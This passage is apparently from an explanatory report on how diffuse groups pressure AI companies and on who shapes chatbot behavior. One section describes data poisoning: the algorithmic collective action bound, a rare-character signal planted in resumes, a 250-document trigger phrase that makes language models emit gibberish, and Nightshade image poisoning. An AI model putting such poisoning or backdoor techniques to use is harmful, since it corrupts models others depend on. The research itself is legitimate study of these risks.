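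The trial was then due to start on September 8, 2026, but Orrick postponed the schedule twice that year, both times at the artists' request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Stability AI opposed the latest delay. Orrick will consider whether to certify the class, and whether either side should win without a trial, on September 29, 2027. There is no trial date. Thousands of artists may therefore wait four years and eight months to learn whether the lawsuit can represent them.

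Large companies are waiting too. Getty Images, which licenses millions of photos, is due to go to trial against Stability AI in January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are still fighting Midjourney in court, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. These cases weaken the claim that developers settle with organized groups first, at least for image generators. But the delay probably hurts the artists more, because Getty can keep licensing photos to other AI companies while it waits.

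### Data workers' associations

Data workers in Kenya have organized despite working for different firms. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labeled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. Others later founded the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, clear contracts and mental-health support. Kenyan law requires an employer to recognize a union that represents a simple majority of its eligible employees, but the rule does little for workers whom platforms treat as contractors.

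Their best results so far have come in court. A group of 184 Facebook moderators sued Meta and two outsourcing firms in Kenya in 2023 over mass dismissals. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it didn't employ the moderators or operate in the country. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the case against Meta could continue. The ruling didn't decide whether Meta had done anything wrong, but it made it harder for a foreign company to avoid responsibility by hiring through a contractor.

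Companies can still leave a country. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly cut off its workers in Kenya. Much data work can move to another country overnight, which is a problem for any national union of data workers. Unions from several countries formed a global alliance of content moderators in Nairobi in April 2025, partly to prevent companies from pitting workers in different countries against each other. But a worldwide alliance has more members to coordinate, and no single labor law obliges a company to meet with it.

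### Collective licenses and machine-readable terms

Collective licensing could make it worthwhile for AI companies to buy rights from small rights holders. In April 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans for a generative AI training license for authors and publishers too small to negotiate their own. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society would pass on the writers' payments. In a survey of 13,574 of its members, about 81 percent said they would welcome a collective license, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*.

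Some creators don't want a licensing deal. In the survey of British photographers, 89.9 percent were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning. They might reasonably prefer not to sell their work to a competitor, or they might change their minds if someone made a serious offer.

The larger problem is finding buyers for a license. A developer that thinks it can train for free has no reason to buy one, and it can train in another country. Getty dropped the training part of its British lawsuit against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court then ruled in November 2025 that the model itself was not an infringing copy. A British collective license therefore appeals mainly to developers that train in Britain or want to avoid lawsuits elsewhere.

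In *Labor not property*, Parker and Goldenfein (2025) object to licensing for another reason. They argue that nobody expects artists to negotiate individually over datasets this large, so intermediaries will do it and keep much of the benefit. They also doubt that anyone can divide the fees fairly, since paying by popularity would give most of the money to a few stars, and paying by volume would reward prolific imitators over the people they imitate. They would rather treat creative work as labor, with minimum standards for workers. This might help with commissions, but it is less clear how it would help an illustrator whose pictures a developer copied years ago without hiring anyone.

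Website owners can now state their terms in a form that crawlers can read. In September 2025 Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and other companies backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets owners ask for payment each time a crawler visits their site or a model uses its content. An associated collective is meant to negotiate for its members, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. No major AI developer had agreed to pay under the standard when it launched. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began testing a stricter system that blocks crawlers unless their operators pay. Small sites that use it don't have to enforce their terms themselves, but it doesn't affect copies that developers already have.

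### How a small group can change a trained model

Creators can also withhold data without a license or lawsuit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that websites had rapidly restricted AI crawlers in a single year. By 2024, these restrictions fully covered more than 28 percent of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used training dataset. PetaPixel reports that photographers in the British survey had 46 percent fewer images on their websites. Photographers who take pictures down may lose customers, though.

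A group can have a larger effect by changing its data than by removing it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic worked out how large such a group needs to be. In their model, a company trains a classifier on data from many people. The group adds an unusual signal to its own data and attaches a label of its choice. It succeeds if the classifier learns to give that label to anything containing the signal.

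If the company's classifier fits the data as well as possible, the success rate S has a guaranteed minimum:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the share of the data that the group controls, and ξ is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data. The term Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that other data links the signal to a different label. A classifier chooses the most common label among similar examples, so the group only has to outnumber the few outsiders who use the same signal.

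Suppose one outsider in 10,000 uses the signal and Δ is 1. A group with 0.5 percent of the data is guaranteed to succeed at least 98 percent of the time. With 0.05 percent of the data, the guarantee falls to 80 percent, and with 0.01 percent it falls to almost zero. Hardt and colleagues tested the idea by inserting a rare character into some of the tens of thousands of resumes they had from a freelancing platform. Groups with less than 1 percent of the resumes could reliably control how a language model classified texts containing the character.

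Later tests mostly support the idea but also show its limits. Joachim Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who added one song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of a recommendation system's training data got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as a typical song that appeared equally often in that data. Omri Ben-Dov and colleagues (2024) found that a group's success depends on the company's training method, so a tactic that works on one model might fail on another.

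Large language models may be easier to influence than these percentages suggest. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in a model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had trained on far more text.

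Artists already have tools based on a similar principle. Nightshade, from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture that can teach an image generator to confuse, say, dogs with cats. But researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere built LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98 percent accuracy and could remove them. A developer can keep updating such defenses and use them on pictures it has already copied, which the artist can no longer change.

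None of these experiments showed a group winning payment. To get paid, someone would have to tell the developer which people had altered the data, name a price, and credibly promise that everyone would stop. A scattered group would therefore need an organization to negotiate payment, even if it could sabotage the data without one.

### Why developers say they should not have to pay

AI companies rely first on fair use. Suno and Udio, for example, argue that copying a recording is lawful when it is an invisible step in making a new product that doesn't infringe, as Parker and Goldenfein explain. If courts agree, scattered creators will have no American copyright claim over training itself.

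Developers also argue that any one work is worth almost nothing to them. When authors sued Meta, the company cited an expert who found that adding a single book changed its model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06 percent, which Meta considered no different from noise. This may be true, but the same reasoning applies to every book in the dataset. If 100,000 novels together were worth $500 million to a developer, they would be worth an average of $5,000 each, even if removing any one of them made no measurable difference. The argument explains a single novelist's weak bargaining position better than it justifies paying novelists as a group nothing.

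The cost of finding owners is a stronger argument. Meta told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a licensing requirement would cause chaos as developers tried to identify millions of rights holders, each of whom would be owed very little. For anonymous pictures scattered across the web, the search could easily cost more than the payment. The Anthropic settlement showed that books are easier to trace, because they have ISBNs, registration records and publishers with address lists. Illustrators have no comparable system, and someone would have to pay to build one.

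## Cases that go against the pattern

AI companies have mostly ignored illustrators and data workers, as we would expect if organization matters. But ChatGPT's subscribers are at least as scattered, and OpenAI gave in to them within about a day. Joint action has also failed, as when thousands of eminent people signed a common statement and AI companies carried on regardless. If organization matters as much as the music and Hollywood cases suggest, something else must have given the subscribers their influence.

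### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Software now chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, the change disrupted some users' routines, and several said they had canceled their subscriptions in protest. Others felt they had lost something like a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes.

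The next day Sam Altman promised, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. The model was back by the following week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

The users had no negotiator and didn't need one, because canceling a subscription, unlike funding a lawsuit, has no free-rider problem. Someone who no longer likes ChatGPT saves $20 a month by leaving, whether or not anyone else leaves. If 100,000 people (an invented number) had left, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year. The concession also took little work, since OpenAI still had the model and only had to put it back on a menu.

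But Altman had promised only to watch GPT-4o's usage while deciding how long to keep it. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had gained the warmth people missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity among the people who had asked for it, because the promise covered paying subscribers and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1 percent of all users equals 2 percent of paying users.

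*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users so attached to GPT-4o that they began building their own versions of it. OpenAI still removed the model from ChatGPT, although programmers could reach it through the company's paid API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The remaining users were too few for their cancellations to hurt the company. They also had no agreement to enforce, whereas the Hollywood unions' AI terms bind studios until a fixed date, even if attention fades.

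### Parents, attorneys general and chatbots for minors

Parents have changed chatbots in more lasting ways. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. He had used GPT-4o, so OpenAI heard from grieving parents and devoted users about the same product in the same month. OpenAI's announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o doesn't mention the lawsuits, and outsiders can't tell how much they affected the decision.

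OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and by January 2026 it was using software in most countries to predict which users were under 18. Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that minors would lose open-ended chats with its characters. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) points out that it did this before any of the families' lawsuits had ended. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026.

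Olson's theory is mostly consistent with the lawsuits themselves, because a parent who has lost a child has a large stake. Other families then benefited without suing. Pi and colleagues describe how public-interest groups also helped the parents by coordinating several similar cases against Character.AI, which made the deaths look like a recurring risk instead of isolated tragedies.

State attorneys general did most of what an organized group would have done for scattered users. Most are elected, and they can investigate and sue on the public's behalf without collecting dues. In August 2025, 44 of them warned leading AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had additional power over OpenAI because they oversee its nonprofit parent and were reviewing its plan to restructure, which they might have blocked.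 That made them harder to ignore than an angry customer when they told the company in September that they were worried about young users' safety.

Character.AI could also make the change without losing many users, since it said that minors were less than a tenth of them. But teenagers who liked the chats are a diffuse group too, and the company ended the chats without giving them a say, because adults demanded that it protect them.

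### Votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They sided against the industry in 40, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejecting 13 that would have helped them (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

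Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, puts the overall vote against data centers at 77 percent. Some measures were only advisory, and towns that hold such votes probably have more opponents than towns that don't. But opposition was also broad in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, where 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

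A ballot solves much of the free-rider problem because voting takes so little effort. Someone already at the polls for a Senate race needs only a few more seconds to mark a box about data centers. Somebody still has to draft the question, collect signatures and give up weekends to get it onto the ballot. According to Mahoney, citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a grassroots movement called Conserve Ohio supported measures in ten towns, and that all of them passed. So the neighbors had some organization, but it needed only a few committed people in each town, not money from everyone who would benefit.

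It also beat a much richer opponent. The political fund Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, spent millions with affiliated groups on races around the country. Ruddock, who opposes the fund, says the spending achieved little.

Developers and builders have not accepted every result. About 80 percent of voters in Trenton, Ohio, backed a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts of power. Prologis, a real estate company, was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, and reports have linked the project to Amazon. Prologis sued the city nine days after the vote, arguing that the ban cannot undo its permits because it has relied on them and spent more than $42 million. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data center because the application came before stricter rules. One of its developers made at least a small voluntary accommodation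 by saying it would try to meet as many of the new rules as possible.

These cases suggest that a ballot is better at stopping future projects than one already under construction. A yes-or-no question also gives voters no way to offer approval in return for lower electricity bills or a quieter cooling system, which an organized group could bargain for.

### Culpepper on quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business gets its way most easily on issues that ordinary voters ignore, a theory that fits the ballots well. He found that the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands generally followed what organized managers wanted. Takeover rules are technical and dull. Politicians had little to gain from learning about them, so they relied on the managers' expertise, and reporters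 tended to do the same.

That advantage shrinks when voters start to care. Expertise and lobbyists still help, but a politician who sides with business may now lose an election over it. In Culpepper's contrasting case, executive pay, public anger pushed governments to act against managers' wishes.

Texas seems to have followed this course in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits on September 21, six weeks before the election. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium. By contrast, bills to regulate data centers failed repeatedly in Virginia and Georgia, according to Data Center Working Group's *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*. The group, which campaigns for such laws, now counts nine governors or governors-elect who have promised or begun pauses. Politicians like Hinojosa fit James Q. Wilson's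 description of the entrepreneurs that scattered beneficiaries need. Trumbull expected diffuse interests to do well in this kind of public contest.

Culpepper wrote about governments, so his argument may not apply to companies' own decisions. It fits the case of GPT-4o reasonably well, since OpenAI brought the model back while the press was covering the launch of GPT-5 and retired it six months later. The effects of attention last longer when an institution has to act on it. For example, a city charter still bans large data centers after press coverage ends, and an attorney general's investigation stays open.

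To have an effect, attention also has to reach someone who can make the decision. The celebrities OpenAI protected in Sora 2 were also prominent, but they had publicity rights and a union behind them. Other prominent people have gotten much less from attention alone.

### What the mathematicians could not withhold

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. Terence Tao was among them. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because the real goal is understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

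The race continued after the declaration. On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation and wrote that an internal version of its model Claude had found the core algorithm without human input. Both companies may have begun this work before the declaration, but neither held it back.

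Mathematicians have had no more success in changing how AI developers assign credit for papers. Thousands of them signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. But OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

The medalists have as much prestige as any group in science, and their claim is legitimate in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, but they seem to have little power over a company that ignores them. Copyright doesn't protect a conjecture or a method of proof, so they have nothing to sue over or license. They aren't the companies' employees, apart from any who consult for them, so they can't strike. They could once have refused to check AI-generated proofs, but OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described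 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Mathematicians also could not easily organize a boycott of AI models. Quanta reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. A mathematician who stopped using it would fall behind colleagues who continued, while one lost subscription would barely affect the companies. By contrast, the subscribers who left ChatGPT over GPT-4o had an incentive to leave because they disliked the product.

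Mathematicians control journals, university hiring and prizes. If journals refused papers that named a model as an author, companies that want mathematicians' recognition would have a reason to stop listing models as authors, though they could still announce results on their own websites, as they do now. The Leiden signatories are therefore better placed to influence authorship than the medalists are to influence the choice of problems, but only if editors and hiring committees act on the declaration.

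Earlier appeals did no better. In 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. Its signers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, but the labs did not pause. Pi and colleagues record the outcome as symbolic or none, as they do for an activist's hunger strike against Anthropic. They think such demands fail partly because the harms are still in the future and partly because the demands threaten the companies' main business, neither of which was true of the demand to restore an old chatbot.

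### The majority that wants AI to slow down

Most Americans agree with part of that letter. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent chose "too fast", including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. People can hold this view without wanting to give anything up for it, so the poll is weak evidence of how much slower they would like AI to develop or what they would give up to slow it.

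AI companies have taken small steps in the same direction. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Meanwhile, on November 18, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

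The public should not be credited with the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and a more organized group had asked for something similar. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company can replace a lost customer more easily than it can replace a leading researcher. Still, it is unclear how much the letter influenced Amodei, who may simply have agreed with it.

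The wider public has no equivalent means of acting on its preference. A person can cancel a chatbot subscription, but loses the use of the chatbot and slows development by an amount too small to measure. No state had the speed of AI on its ballot. Voters could only block data centers, and their reasons were mostly local ones such as water, noise and utility bills. These local objections may still give people who want AI to slow down some of what they want. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity.

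### Studies of contested and abandoned systems

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so larger collections are helpful. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of an identifiable organization. They found the disputes in an incident database, news reports and earlier research, then coded who objected, how the organization responded and what happened. Many of the disputes concern government agencies or employers that used AI rather than the companies that develop it.

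Affected individuals acted without a public-interest group, a professional or labor group, or a regulator in only two of the 43 cases. An Air Canada customer won compensation after the airline's chatbot misled them about a fare. A McDonald's customer who objected to how the company handled voice data got nothing. In the table below, which is tallied from the study's list of cases, a result is concrete if the study recorded compensation, a repair, a policy change, the end of the system or a similar outcome, even if the dispute continues.

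| Who took part (the rows overlap) | Disputes | Concrete result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected individuals | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| Public-interest groups | 31 | 21 (68%) |
| Labor, professional and employee groups | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Regulators | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| All disputes | 43 | 30 (70%) |

Labor and professional groups did slightly better than the rest, but two fewer successes would have erased the difference. The fact that only two people acted alone is probably more informative. Individuals may rarely get far enough to make news, or groups may join any dispute that looks winnable. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only publicly visible disputes, and they left out general online discussion, so the revolt over GPT-4o might not have qualified.

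Researchers found that success depended on three conditions at once: harm traceable to a particular decision, an alternative the organization could easily adopt, and a body able to enforce a change. They also found that a strong coalition could not make up for a missing condition. British students had all three in 2020, when the government canceled exams and used an algorithm to adjust their grades. The students could see their marked-down grades, teachers had already supplied estimates, and the government dropped the algorithm within days. The students were a scattered group of teenagers, though schools and unions supported them.

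An organized group's success also depends on what the company is able to do, as two campaigns by Google employees show. The employees had much the same organization in both. In 2018 their protests led Google not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military. Protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, have not ended it. Pi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to a term in the Nimbus contract that prevents Google from withdrawing.

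Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, started with systems that organizations had already abandoned. They found 91 among the 2,109 entries in another public incident database, about 4 percent. Objections from users, activists, experts or other outsiders contributed to about half of the 91 abandonments (the paper gives 48 in one place and 45 in another). The sample has no cases where people objected and the organization kept the system, so it cannot show how often objecting works.

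They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that they thought their organizations should have abandoned. Technical and other development problems were a factor in 14 of these 17, and outside or user feedback in 8. The survey is tiny and its participants volunteered, but it helps correct for a bias in the incident database, where most projects had already reached the public. Many projects in the survey ended before any outsider could have complained.

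Even when developers retreat after public criticism, they may have another reason. Stanford researchers took down a demonstration of their language model Alpaca after critics warned about misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh note that a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. Retreats can also be temporary. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh, where Tempe's residents had no vote.

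## Who is consulted about how AI models should behave

People who dislike a chatbot's answer rarely know which decision made it answer that way. Pi and colleagues found that objections to AI tend to succeed only when people can trace the harm to a particular decision. Several groups shape how a model behaves, but its developer makes most of the decisions internally.

### How developers set a model's behavior

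After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue text in the style of its training data. Developers then shape its behavior in roughly four steps:

1. Staff write rules. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* the company calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude.
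2. Raters compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, following the company's instructions.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each response a score.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its responses score well.

AI now does part of the raters' work. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic relies less on human feedback because Claude critiques and revises its own responses against the constitution. Anthropic says Claude also ranks possible responses and writes training conversations based on the constitution. This shifts influence from the raters to the people who write the constitution.

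Raters were never a sample of the public anyway. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022, and their job was to apply the company's instructions. Training can also exaggerate whatever the majority of raters prefer. The usual method assumes that a rater picks response A over response B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. Then d is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The developer trains the main model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its earlier behavior. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before, the odds of a blunt answer become, in theory, e^(d/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the pull toward the earlier behavior. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the odds are about 4,800 to 1. The 30 percent who prefer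 gentle answers would almost never get one, unless they asked for it or the developer had trained the model to adapt to them.

### Whose instructions come first

Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a bank's help desk. That company adds its own instructions, which users usually don't see. OpenAI calls these business customers "developers" and Anthropic calls them "operators."

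OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's hard rules come first, then the business customer's instructions, then the user's. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as those on helping with catastrophic or violent acts, and nobody outside OpenAI can change them. A user who asks for help making a bomb should therefore be refused. Other rules are defaults that businesses or users can override. For example, a user who asks for an insulting "roast" should usually get one, despite a default against abuse.

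Anthropic uses a similar order of trust, with itself first, then operators, then users. It also gives users some protections that operators cannot remove. For example, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Neither order includes people who are affected by a conversation but aren't part of it. If a landlord uses Claude to negotiate with a tenant, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the tenant but not to represent the tenant's interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers." Outsiders therefore depend on the company to write rules that protect them. OpenAI has such a rule for copyright owners. It tells models to respect creators' rights and not, for instance, to reproduce a song's full lyrics on request. Unlike the tenant, copyright owners can also sue over copied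 lyrics.

| Group | How it can influence behavior | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Write and approve the rules, run the training | Law and management |
| Raters | Compare responses | The company's instructions |
| Business customers | Instruct the model in their own products | Hard rules, some protections for users |
| Users | Give instructions and feedback, cancel | Hard rules, business customers' instructions |
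| Invited experts and organizations | Comment on drafts and policies | The company chooses them and can ignore them |
| Survey participants | Answer the company's questions | The company decides what to do with the answers |
| Affected people who don't use the model | Complain, sue, go to a regulator | No standing in the order of instructions |

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. One of the Spec's stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate," which gives some indirect influence to regulators and to a public that might appeal to them.

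Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It acknowledges outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors. Willison (2026) found that two of the 15 outsiders named were Catholic clergy. Some of Anthropic's specialized models don't fully fit the constitution, so some customers may be getting models with different rules.

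### Whom AI practitioners consult

Most companies that build AI products consult people for commercial reasons. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, interviewed ten of them, and read 56 guidance documents from bodies such as the OECD and the UN. The documents often recommend consultation as a way to give affected people more power, but only 11 percent of the practitioners gave that as a reason. More common reasons were to understand people's needs (58 percent) and to make the product easier to use (48 percent).

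Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it. Typical users took part in 58 percent of the projects. The general public took part in only 4 percent, although 28 percent of practitioners thought their system affected it. People who were affected without using the system took part in 11 percent, although 32 percent of practitioners thought their system affected such people.

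Consultation also tended to come late, when outsiders could test a prototype but had little say in its purpose. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its users or other affected people. One described warning managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and learning that they cared mainly about reputation. The interviewee summed up the managers' attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit."

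These practitioners came mainly from a paid survey site and worked on all kinds of AI products, so the results provide little direct evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. The interviewees had volunteered for further research on consultation, so they may care about it more than their colleagues do. If so, the average company could be worse at consultation than the interviews suggest.

Practitioners who seldom hear from the public may also hold different views from it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the 2025 answers of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Thirty-one percent of the practitioners thought companies should be allowed to train on publicly available copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with 4 percent of the public. The public was also more likely to see AI's current effect on society as negative (83 percent, compared with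 46 percent of practitioners).

The sample is too unusual to give reliable national percentages. Most respondents were European, they came from mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30 percent of the public group worked in technology. But even among practitioners, 64 percent opposed training on copyrighted work without consent, which complicates the idea that developers ignore consent because their staff see nothing wrong with it. Many of these practitioners were academics, who have no say in company policy, but companies evidently can't count on the whole field to agree with them.

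### What developers have asked the public

Developers have also run public input exercises, which use surveys, votes or discussions to gather ordinary people's views on how models should behave. No developer promised to follow the results of the exercises described below.

#### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, gave participants the most control over the questions. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The organizers supplied some initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, and turned those with broad support into a constitution. Only about half of its ideas were also in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

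Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased than the other on tests covering nine social characteristics, and about as good at language and math. These results don't support one objection a company might have raised, that public input would make the model noticeably worse.

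The model based on the public's principles was for research, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for its commercial models. But it added one principle from the exercise to that constitution, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. The constitution of January 2026 is new and much longer, and was written mainly by Anthropic's staff.

#### Meta's community forums

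In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about chatbots. Participants read background material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. A second forum, in 2024, involved people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

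In the first forum, majorities thought that chatbots should be able to draw on a user's past conversations if the user knew. In early 2025, Meta let its assistant remember details from past chats. This is consistent with what participants wanted, but a chatbot that remembers its users is also more useful and harder to leave, so Meta might well have added the feature without asking. Meta chose the forum's subject and said only that the results would inform its work. A forum that rejected something the company wanted to do would better test whether participants' views affect its decisions.

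#### OpenAI's collective alignment work

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. By February 2025, it had been running its own pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller exercise, in which the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained each ranking.

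OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. The participants never read the Model Spec, so this agreement is not direct evidence that they support its rules. The model had also trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

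Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences but declined to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply adopting the majority view. Someone judging a single political message has no reason to consider the effect of a campaign generating a million of them. But the company could have told participants about that risk and asked again. It acknowledged that it had not checked its final proposals with them. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

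Two months later, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025, though OpenAI missed that date. He presented the change as treating adults like adults. The participants may have had some influence on the decision, but customers who wanted the feature might have too.

#### Anthropic's surveys and interviews

Anthropic's recent exercises are much larger but focus less on particular behavior. In December 2025 an AI interviewer talked with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer asked 80,508 people what they wanted from AI, whether they had gotten it, and what they feared, The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports. The interviews left out people who avoid Claude, as well as non-users whose work Anthropic trained it on without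 their knowledge.

A survey by Anthropic (2026) included non-users. YouGov polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, mostly asking them to choose from lists of hopes, harms and policies. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed, while 43 percent trusted independent experts. When asked how to make sure that AI benefits humanity, respondents most often chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm.

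Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the company turns its research findings into changes to Claude's behavior. Anthropic named no such change when it published the survey, and an engineer can't use a general fear of job loss to decide how Claude should answer a question. The survey's margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, but measuring public opinion more precisely does not oblige Anthropic to act on it.

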